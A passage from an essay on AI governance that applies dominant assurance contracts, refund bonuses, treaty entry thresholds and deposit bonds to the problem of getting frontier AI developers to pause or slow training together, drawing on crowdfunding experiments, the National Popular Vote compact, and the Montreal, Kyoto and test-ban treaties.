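Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a refund bonus, which a sponsor pays to those who signed if too few others did. This rules out the outcome in which nobody signs. The contract is called "dominant" because signing is each party's best choice whatever the others do.

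Let N be the number of people who receive the offer and K the number who must accept for the contract to take effect. If fewer than K accept, the sponsor pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays S and everyone receives a benefit worth V. When K equals N, a single refusal makes the contract fail, so anyone who refuses gets nothing. Anyone who accepts gets V − S if everyone else accepts too, and F otherwise. Accepting is therefore strictly better as long as V is greater than S and F is greater than zero.

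For the five developers, V is 5 and S is 3. With a bonus of 0.5 and a threshold of five, a developer that signs scores 2 if all the others sign and 0.5 if they don't. Refusing scores 0 in both cases, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, where the promise to repay depositors prevents the bank run that would have made repayment necessary.

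With a threshold of four, the bonus still rules out failure as a stable outcome, because a developer that expected the contract to fail would sign to collect the money. The bonus doesn't give the fifth developer a reason to join, because its payoff is 4 if it stays out and 2 if it signs. If each developer signs only with some probability, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of reaching four signatures from 46 to about 65 percent.

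#### How large the bonus must be

The bonus has to exceed what a developer loses by signing a contract that then fails. It doesn't have to cover the cost of delaying training, because the sponsor pays it only if the delay never happens. If a failed contract would lose each signer $20 million, a bonus of $25 million each would be enough. If all five developers must sign for the contract to take effect, the sponsor would owe at most $100 million, when four sign and one refuses. But if investors would reduce each company's value by $1 billion for having signed, the sponsor would need more than $4 billion.

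A bonus can also be too large. The five developers share 10 points if the contract succeeds. If E refuses and the other four each collect a bonus of 3, they receive 12 in total and could give E part of that in return for refusing.

The harder problem is that a sponsor can't know how much each developer values a joint delay. Suppose E thinks the danger is slight and values each delay at 0.5 instead of 1. Joint restraint would then give E 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. If E expects the other four to sign, it refuses, and the sponsor has to pay those four.

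Tabarrok extends his model to cover private values like E's. In one example, a large group's values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The sponsor's best contract then succeeds only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the contribution. For a frontier developer, the contribution is the cost of a six-month delay, which could be billions of dollars. If values instead cluster closely around the average, the contract almost always succeeds. A tiny bonus is therefore enough only if developers agree fairly closely about the danger, which they currently don't.

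*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the result above some minimum. With only five developers, a sponsor could at least study each one closely before making the offer.

#### Who would pay

In Tabarrok's model, the sponsor is an entrepreneur who collects a payment S from each participant and keeps whatever is left after building the dike. A pause in AI training would bring in no such revenue, so a foundation or a government would probably have to fund the payments owed to signers if too few developers sign. Either might be reluctant to promise money to some of the world's richest companies.

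A developer could also fund the bonus itself, which would help answer the objection that a conditional offer never has to be kept. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, show that entrepreneurs with strong crowdfunding projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses, because they are less likely to have to pay them. Investors can therefore treat a bonus as evidence of quality. Suppose Anthropic offered $100 million to each rival that signed a joint delay, payable if the contract failed. If Anthropic was bluffing and counting on one rival to refuse, it would owe money to all the others that signed. If it wanted the delay and had good reason to think everyone would sign, it could expect to pay little or nothing.

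### Experiments with thresholds and refund bonuses

Economists have tested these ideas mainly with students and small sums of money. Cadsby and Maynes found in 1999 that a money-back guarantee helped groups reach a threshold, especially when the threshold was high. They also found that people contributed less when they had to give everything or nothing, which is close to the choice a developer faces over a fixed pause. Croson and Marks found in 2000 that groups succeeded more often when the total benefit was large compared with the cost.

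*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) was the first test of refund bonuses. Everyone chose a contribution at the same time. Without a bonus, groups of ten funded their project 20 to 30 percent of the time. Bonuses could raise the success rate, but very large ones lowered it, as the theory predicts.

Later experiments copied crowdfunding sites more closely. Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, put 120 students into groups of ten. A project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. The group had two minutes to pledge and could see the pledges as they came in. If the total reached 300, every student received the value of the project, including those who had pledged nothing. If it fell short, the students got their money back, and in some rounds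 they also received a bonus of 10 or 20 percent of their pledge.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) used almost the same set-up and added a bonus only for pledges made in the first minute.

| Groups of ten | No bonus | 20% bonus | 20% bonus for early pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Zubrickas, one project | 58% | About the same | – |
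| Cason and Zubrickas, two projects at once | 30% | About 60% | – |
| Cason and colleagues, two projects at once | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |

In August 2026, Tabarrok summed up this work in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) by writing that he and his colleagues had put refund bonuses to the test "and they work!" The table supports him when groups have two projects to choose from, but not when they have one. Cason and Zubrickas suggest that students with a single project, and time to watch one another's pledges, could coordinate well enough without a bonus. A second project makes it less obvious where everyone else's money will go. (The last two rows aren't fully independent, because the 2021 paper reuses some of the earlier data.)

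AI developers in 2026 were in something like the two-project situation. They had a speed limit on self-improvement, capability thresholds, a voluntary accord and a joint slowdown to consider, each with different supporters. A bonus attached to one text might help just by showing everyone which one to sign.

The experiments also show how these contracts fail. In the 2021 experiment, failed projects without a bonus fell short by an average of 86 out of 300, compared with 29 when all pledges earned a bonus. Real crowdfunding projects often fall short too. Cason and Zubrickas report that only 36 percent of Kickstarter's projects had reached their target by October 2018, and about 84 percent of the failures had raised no more than a fifth of it. Many of those were probably bad projects, but the same pattern would be expected if people held back because they expected others to.

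Developers might succeed less often than these students did. A group of students could still reach 300 if two members gave nothing, because the others could give more, but a contract that needs all five developers fails if one doesn't sign. On the other hand, the 2017 experiment found that coordinating without a bonus was harder in larger groups, which suggests that five developers might do better than ten students.

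### The National Popular Vote compact

The best-known assurance contract in politics is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which US states have been joining for 20 years. Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, in which most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. States that join the compact agree to give theirs to the winner of the national vote instead. The compact takes effect only when its members hold a majority of the electoral votes, 270 out of 538. Until then, members award their votes as they did before joining.

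Virginia joined the compact in April 2026, bringing the total to 222 electoral votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). After the November elections, NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) identified five more states where Democrats will soon control the whole government: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they have 61 votes, and the compact needs 48 more. Pennsylvania has 19 of those votes and Michigan has 15, so if either refused, the other four states would fall short.

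The National Popular Vote organisation publishes the full text, and several of its terms would suit an agreement among developers:

- **The threshold counts votes instead of states.** Developers could likewise count shares of the computing power used for frontier training, so that a small company's signature would not weigh as much as OpenAI's.
- **Every member must enact the agreement "in substantially the same form".** This avoids disputes over whether two promises match.
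- **A date settles whether the agreement is active.** The compact governs an election only if it has enough members on 20 July of that year.
- **Members can't leave at the last moment.** A state may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next term's winner has qualified. A state therefore can't wait to see who is ahead and then leave.

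The order in which states have joined is less encouraging, because the members so far are all led by Democrats and the missing votes would come from battleground states, which have the most influence to lose. The New Republic's *Democrats Win Enough Seats Nationwide to End Electoral College* reports that Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed the compact in 2019 because it would weaken the state's role in presidential elections. Michigan's Democrats failed to pass it when they held full control in 2023 and 2024. According to NPR, Arizona's governor once supported the compact but has not commented recently, and leaders in all five states must decide whether they want to be the ones who bring it into effect.

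Early members risked little by joining because the compact was so far from taking effect. The last few signatures are the hardest to get because they bring it into effect. A contract among AI developers could stall in the same way, with cautious companies signing early and the leading developer, or the one that sees the least danger, staying out.

Once the compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, they decide the election whatever the other states do. A pause among developers would lack this advantage, because a developer that hasn't joined could build the dangerous system. The compact may still face a court challenge, because the Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between states.

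### A walkout by AI researchers

In May 2026, a writer on an online forum proposed that individual researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs did the same. Their absence would delay the training of new models, whether or not their employers signed a pledge themselves.

Under the plan, a survey would first ask researchers under what conditions they would take part. A website would then collect pledges and publish a running total for each company, identified only by a letter. If the total reached the threshold, the pledgers would take leave, refuse any work except safety research, or walk out. The writer had seven companies in mind: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

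The inspiration came from biology, where researchers had voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

A conditional pledge suits employees because someone who walks out alone risks a career and barely slows the company. A few hundred people leaving together would be much harder to replace or punish. But the plan has serious obstacles:

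- **Signing is risky even if nothing happens.** An employer that found out might retaliate, so pledgers need anonymity. The website would also have to check that they really work where they claim to, and the writer knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address.
- **Some researchers have much more to lose.** A foreign employee on an H-1B visa who lost a job in the United States would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing their jobs.
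- **Every company matters.** One reader estimated that the less cautious labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would fail without their staff.
- **Researchers may become less necessary.** As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a walkout will slow it less.

Nobody could force a researcher to honour the pledge either, so it would depend on conscience and colleagues' opinions. The writer could not run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

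More than a thousand people signed the employees' letter of July, but signing didn't require them to risk their pay, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would join a walkout. The proposed survey would be an easy way to find out. Even a pledge that never reached its threshold would show the public how many researchers were prepared to make a sacrifice, though a low count could equally suggest that few are very worried.

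### Signing in secret or in stages

The first company to sign any of these contracts takes the largest risk, because its investors and customers learn that it is willing to stop, while its rivals may never sign.

One remedy is for a trusted intermediary to collect signatures privately and publish them only if they reach the threshold. A failed attempt would then do a signer very little harm. In the five-developer example, the harm from signing would fall back towards zero, the point at which signing is never worse than refusing. But secrecy also protects companies that refuse. OpenAI might have been slower to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators if Anthropic had asked in private.

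Developers could instead sign publicly, one after another. Suppose all five must sign and each knows the others' scores. If four have signed, E scores 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. D can predict this and signs too. The same reasoning applies to C, B and A, so A can safely go first. This solves the first-signer problem without a bonus, but only if A is confident that no later developer privately prefers to race.

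With a threshold of four, signing in turn has the opposite effect on A. If A publicly and permanently refuses to sign, the contract needs all four remaining companies. Each of them gets 1 if the contract takes effect and 0 if it doesn't, so all four sign, and A gets 4 as the outsider. A company that can convincingly rule itself out early is therefore in the best position.

If the offer stays open until a deadline, developers may wait. In the 2021 experiment, students who could earn a bonus by pledging at any time tended to wait until the final seconds, and some projects failed because the students misjudged one another at the end. Limiting the bonus to the first minute raised the average total at the halfway point from about 165 to 234 out of 300, and students kept contributing after the bonus expired. In groups without a bonus, low early pledges made people less likely to give later.

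Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice that fundraisers first ask those who will certainly give, and then show the list of their names to those who might. The organiser of a contract among developers could similarly approach the most willing companies privately and publish their names together. A bonus that expired a few weeks before the signing deadline would give the remaining companies a reason to sign early.

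## Which developers must sign, and what outsiders can do

Whoever organizes a pledge must decide whose signatures count before collecting any. In the example of five developers, a threshold of five gave each of them a veto, and a threshold of four let one benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself. That example assumed that no sixth company could build the same model. By late 2026, several companies, most of them in China, were probably less than a year behind the leading group.

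A developer that doesn't sign shares in the safety a pause brings and also gains an advantage over the developers that did. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that rivals can use every week that a company holds back to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. The threshold for the pledge to take effect has to be high enough to keep these gains small, but if it requires every developer to sign, the least willing one can block the pledge.

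### Entry rules in three treaties

Governments face the same choice when they negotiate treaties, and they have settled it in different ways.

| Treaty | Agreed | What it needed to take effect | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | September 1987 | 11 ratifications, from parties with at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption | 1 January 1989 |
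| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | December 1997 | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 16 February 2005 |

The 44 states on the test-ban list took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. At the end of 2025, nine of their ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty out of force. The rule is attractive because no nuclear power has to give up testing for good while another remains free to test. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway, although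 a government can abandon a voluntary halt more easily than a treaty. In the 25 years after 1998, only North Korea announced a nuclear test.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, asks for even more. Its proposal calls for a treaty on AI training that all UN member states would sign, which would give a veto to countries with no AI industry at all. (It also urges individual countries to start without waiting.)

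Kyoto's seemingly more forgiving rule gave Russia a veto that nobody could have foreseen from the text alone. The United States produced about 36 percent of the emissions that counted, so the treaty could survive its refusal in 2001. The other industrialised countries produced the remaining 64 percent, but without Russia's share of about 17 percent they fell short of the required 55 percent. Russia won extra credit for its forests and European support for joining the World Trade Organization before it ratified in 2004. The rule also counted only industrialised countries, so the treaty could meet its threshold with no limit on China, which soon became the largest emitter.

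The Montreal Protocol combined its entry rule with measures against countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later restrictions covered products that contained the chemicals, and a 1990 amendment banned exports to non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the controls. Developing countries also received money to help them switch away from the chemicals. Every UN member has since joined.

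### Barrett's limit on voluntary agreements

The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 why agreements without such measures tend to stay small or achieve little. In his model, countries can join or leave freely. Members act in their joint interest, and each outsider acts in its own. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In one version, at most three countries sign, however many there are.

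In a simple version with the five developers, a developer still loses 3 points by delaying, but the benefit each delay brings to every developer can now vary.

| Benefit of each delay to each developer | Developers that sign | Each signer's score | Each outsider's score | Score if all five delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

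Fewer developers sign as the benefit rises, so voluntary agreements are largest where they add least. With a benefit of 1.6, two developers already gain by delaying together, because 2 × 1.6 is more than 3. Suppose a third joins and all three score 1.8. If it then leaves, the other two will still delay, and it will score 3.2. With a benefit of 0.7, four developers would lose by delaying, so a five-developer agreement collapses if anyone leaves, which gives all five a reason to stay.

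An activation threshold can create that threat. If the contract lapses whenever fewer than five developers sign, a deserter ends up with 0. But with a benefit of 1.6, the remaining four would each get 3.4 by carrying on without the deserter, so they would gain by rewriting the contract with a threshold of four. A developer that expects this will refuse to sign and get 6.4 as an outsider. A high threshold therefore works only if every developer believes that the signers won't lower it later.

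Barrett later found that trade restrictions can remove this limit. A ban on trade with outsiders does them little harm when the agreement has few members, but once members make up most of the market, staying out costs more than complying. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so it already covered much of the market when its trade measures began.

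#### Do lower thresholds help?

A laboratory experiment published in 2013 by Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt found no support for one possible reason to lower the threshold, that it would make agreement more likely. Players could set up an institution to provide a public good, but it would govern only those who joined. One rule required everyone to join, another required only part of the group, and a third allowed partial membership only if an attempt to get everyone to join failed. The two weaker rules did not lead to more institutions, and they left room for free riding. Gerber and colleagues concluded that requiring everyone to join worked best.

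This result agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a threshold of four out of five gave each developer a reason to gamble on the others. But the players in the experiment were a fixed group who could all gain from cooperating. The test-ban treaty shows what can happen when the list of required signers includes parties that may prefer no agreement. AI developers should probably require the signature of every company that would gain from joint restraint, and deal with the rest by other means.

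### Counting AI developers

A contract that weights signatures by computing power, as the popular vote compact weights states by electoral votes, can create hidden vetoes like Russia's. Suppose five developers hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the computing power used for frontier training, and a contract needs 60 percent. No developer can block it alone. But if the largest refuses, the other four hold only 65 percent, and any one of them can then block the contract, even the one with 8 percent.

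A contract that sets its threshold by share of computing power can also leave out a close competitor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. On that estimate, the Chinese labs hold about 6 percent of the combined total. A contract that required signatories to hold 90 percent of that total could take effect without any Chinese lab, although Chinese models are only months behind.

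Counting by closeness to the frontier would catch those developers, but it requires agreement on where the frontier is, and Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows the difficulty. It ranked third in the world on a general index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It was also much weaker in some areas than its overall rank suggested. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. A contract based on general ability would have needed to include Moonshot in July, even though a contract meant to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks could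 reasonably have left it out.

No single measure works well for deciding who must sign, so a contract would do better to name the required signatories and update the list on fixed dates. Shares of computing power could then serve as a check that the list covers most frontier training.

#### Who is at the frontier

In late 2026, that list would start with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points in late November. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. In September, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from everyone else (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), but Google's releases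 since then make that view harder to defend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI would probably have to sign as well. They are only a few months behind the three leaders and could catch up if they kept training while the leaders paused.

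### How long a pause could last

Most estimates put Chinese models six months to a year behind American ones. ChinaTalk cites an average gap of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by public release date, and adds about two months because American labs tend to keep their best models internal for longer. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Tom's Hardware reports a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and says recent changes could widen the gap to nine.

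Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months. If every American developer stopped and the Chinese continued at their usual speed, the Chinese would catch up in seven months. If the Americans instead went at half speed, the Chinese would take 14 months to catch up, during which the frontier would advance by seven months' worth of progress. In both cases the lead is used up and the most advanced AI arrives seven months later than it would have, but slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping.

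American developers can delay the frontier for longer before Chinese developers catch up if the Chinese developers also slow down. If Chinese developers worked at three-quarters of their usual speed and American developers at half of theirs, the Chinese developers would catch up after 28 months. By then, the frontier would be 14 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and they copy methods that American labs have shown to work. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months. If American labs released nothing new, Chinese developers would eventually run out of new material to learn from.

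The effect on the American lead therefore depends on the kind of restraint. Delaying training uses up part of the lead, but if American developers keep training and withhold only the finished models, ChinaTalk expects them to preserve their true lead or even widen it. However, withholding models doesn't slow the growth of the labs' internal capabilities, so it does little about dangers that arise during training or internal use. Signers may also lose customers to Chinese models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier.

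Some delays use up little of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. In the same model, the 14-day wait before a new AI system helps build the next one would put them off by longer, about two to four weeks, if the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

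These figures suggest that American developers could hold back together for several months without losing the lead, but they don't support a pause of several years. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project studies how AI development might unfold, believes it will take that long to make the risk very small, and he concludes that China probably has to take part.

### The dispute over China

Amodei accepts the idea of a budget, arguing in his September essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed further, he fears, the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, or would succeed and let China dominate democracies militarily. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8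 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Amodei wants to widen the lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would give both sides more room to negotiate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed measures, including stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, and protection against distillation and theft. Anthropic has claimed that such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The plan would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, then move to testing before release and perhaps a shared speed limit on self-improvement. A full pause would be the last and least likely step.

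Critics doubt that pressuring a rival is a good way to get it to negotiate. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The article argues that the laggard in this model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. Alberto quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which described the September essay as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony.

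#### A coalition that controls the chips

Others argue that a pause can last without everyone joining if its members control what outsiders need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the higher limit. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

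The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has answered the objection that countries outside the agreement would carry on. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate memory production. Outsiders cut off from these suppliers would be left with chips that wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their own citizens to assist banned research anywhere, to stop researchers from moving to a country that had not joined.

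This is a good argument about most outsiders, but it assumes China is a member. Without China, Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect it would last a couple of years. Amodei and MIRI therefore agree that chip controls are powerful, but disagree about whether to use them against China or in cooperation with it.

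Tom's Hardware reports that in the autumn of 2026 the US government tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, allegedly postponed releases as a result. This is some evidence that controlling cloud access works, but DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, which would weaken the controls in time. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new defences cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99 percent, though the company also expects attackers to find ways around them.

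Chinese participation looks desirable but not essential for a pause of a few months. Bessent's objection is much stronger against a pause of several years, and MIRI's reply to that objection works only if China joins.

### Clauses that deal with outsiders

Companies can account for some of this uncertainty in the contract. The simplest protection is to have the pause expire before outsiders are likely to catch up. If estimates of the gap range from three to nine months, a three-month pause is safe under all of them, and signers can renew it if outsiders turn out to be further behind.

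Renewal needs a quick procedure, which the Kyoto Protocol lacked. Its first set of targets ended in 2012. Governments agreed on a second set for the years up to 2020, but three-quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. An AI contract could avoid such a delay by continuing for another three months unless a stated number of signers object.

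#### Suspension when an outsider advances

A suspension clause lets signers resume the restricted work if a non-signer passes a stated level. It resembles the release clauses in companies' own policies, except that the signers agree on the level together and in advance.

Britain, France and the United States used such clauses in the naval treaty they signed in London in 1936. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 unless Japan and the other powers in an earlier treaty accepted the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The treaty also capped battleships at 35,000 tons. When Japan would not say in 1938 whether it was building larger ones, the signers raised their own cap to 45,000. The clauses protected the signers from being stuck with inferior ships but did nothing to restrain Japan, which was secretly building ships of more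 than 60,000 tons.

In the naval example, the signers raised their limits by a set amount and kept the rest of the treaty. A contract among AI developers could likewise allow training up to the outsider's level and no further. The naval example also shows how easily suspicion alone can loosen an agreement, since the signers acted on Japan's silence.

The choice of level matters just as much. Suppose signers had paused to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks and agreed to resume if an outsider came close to them on a general index. Kimi K3 could have ended that pause in July, despite scoring less than half as high as the signers' models on hacking. The pause would have continued if the agreement had used a test of hacking ability instead. Such a test would also make it harder for an outsider to end the pause by tuning a model to do well on popular benchmarks.

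MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach. If outsiders make progress that lets smaller training runs reach dangerous levels, the coalition's technical body can change its limits at once. The change lasts 30 days unless the governing council objects. A country that wants to leave must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and remains subject to sanctions or even sabotage if it then races. These terms prevent one outsider's progress from releasing every member from its commitments, but they depend on governments willing to use force, so a group of companies could not offer them.

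#### Penalties and incentives for non-signers

Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol and ban imports of AI services from countries that stay out. MIRI proposes this, and would also give countries that join access to the coalition's computing clusters. The ban would be easier to apply to a service that runs on a foreign company's servers than to an open-weight model. Under the Protocol, customs officers could stop a shipment of refrigerators, but anyone can copy an open-weight model's files. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the American use of Chinese models is already hard to track.

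Incentives need not depend on borders. If the owners of large data centres signed, they could reserve some capacity for smaller developers that joined the pause, to use for safety research or for running existing models. Google, for example, builds its own models and rents computing power to other AI companies. A developer short of chips might value the reserved capacity more than a few months of training on its own. The offer would mean much less to Meta or SpaceXAI, which already have large data centres.

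## Bonds and other costs that deter a developer from breaking its pledge

A pledge takes effect once enough developers sign it, but a signatory can still break it. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gains 1 point by breaking its pledge, scoring 4 instead of 3. A developer will keep its pledge if it expects to lose at least that much by breaking it, either because its rival would stop cooperating later or because it would forfeit something it has already handed over.

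### What later rounds are worth

Suppose developers A and B face the same choice with each new generation of models, and neither knows which generation will be the last. Each holds back until the other releases, and then releases in every later round. If A cheats, it scores 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every round that follows.

Let δ be the weight A gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. A point two rounds away has weight δ², and so on, so the later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). This sum is at least 1 when δ is at least 0.5. A keeps its promise if δ is 0.6, because cheating would lose it 1.5 points, but cheats if δ is 0.4, because it would lose only 0.67.

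Even a company that plans years ahead can fail this test, because δ also has to allow for the chance that there is no next round. If a new law, a merger or an accident has a 30 percent chance of ending the contest after any round, δ can't be higher than 0.7. Slow detection also makes the test harder to pass. If A can cheat for k rounds before B notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With monthly rounds and a δ of 0.9, the prospect of future losses deters A if B would notice after six months, but not if B would need seven.

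The more serious difficulty is that A might win the race for good by cheating, after which B could no longer punish it. Suppose cheating gives A a probability w of pulling permanently ahead, so that it scores 4 in every later round whatever B does. Otherwise its later scores fall to 2, as before. A cheating A then expects 2 + 2w in each later round, so it keeps its promise only if δ is at least 1/(2(1 − w)). If w is one quarter, δ has to be at least 0.67. If w is one half, A expects 3 in each later round, the same as it would get from restraint, so the threat of punishment can't deter it however much it values the future.

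Nobody knows how large w is, but at least one developer seems to take seriously the possibility that the next few rounds will settle the contest. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October 2026 share prospectus, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes the contest may be settled so soon has little to fear from losing its rivals' cooperation afterwards.

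### How a bond works

A bond can deter cheating even when there is no later round. If a developer lodges an amount L and an adjudicator detects a breach with probability p, cheating gains the developer 1 point and forfeits pL on average, so it keeps its word if pL is at least 1. If detection is certain, a bond of 1 is enough. The bond must be at least 2 if the adjudicator catches half of all breaches, and at least 10 if it catches one in ten.

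Bonds and repeated dealings can also work together. A developer with a δ of 0.4 would lose 0.67 points in later rounds by breaking its pledge if its rival is sure to notice. A bond of 0.33 points would make up the rest of the loss needed to deter it.

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for countries that have no common authority to punish them. For developers, it would work like this:

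1. Each developer lodges its deposit with a neutral institution by a set date.
2. If any developer fails to pay, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody has to hold back.
3. If all of them pay, the period of restraint begins.
4. The institution returns the deposit of each developer that held back, and keeps the deposit of any that didn't.

The deposit has to be larger than a developer's net loss from its own restraint. In the five-developer example, each developer loses 3 points by delaying and gets 1 back, so a deposit of more than 2 makes delaying the best choice whatever the others do, assuming the institution catches every breach. Each developer can therefore expect the others to comply once they have all paid, which makes paying at least as good as refusing.

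Failure is also a stable outcome, as it is in an assurance contract without a refund bonus. Gerber and Wichardt also let the institution keep a small part of each deposit to cover its costs, so joining is no longer free. With a deposit of 2.5 and a fee of 2 percent, a developer that joined would lose 0.05 points if the scheme failed. It should join if it sees more than a 2.5 percent chance that all the others will, so a fee of that size is unlikely to deter anyone.

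A deposit has an advantage over a fine because the developer has already paid it. McEvoy (2025), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, sets two conditions for a penalty among parties that answer to no higher authority: it must be large enough to deter them, and they must believe that someone will impose it. A fine on a powerful company or country often fails to meet the second condition, whereas an institution that holds a deposit only has to refuse to return it.

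Gerber and Wichardt add that participants can bear the burden of proving that they kept their word. This suits a promise to cut emissions better than a promise not to train a model, because a developer would have to prove that something didn't happen.

Participants also have to be able to afford the deposit on top of the restraint. If they can't, Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the task into steps and returning the deposits after each one, so that the same money can secure the next. A bond large enough for one month could then secure a six-month delay. Unlike the month-by-month delay described earlier, this one wouldn't break down at the end, because a bond also covers the last month. But a developer could decline to renew its bond at the end of any month and resume training without losing anything.

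### Laboratory tests of deposits

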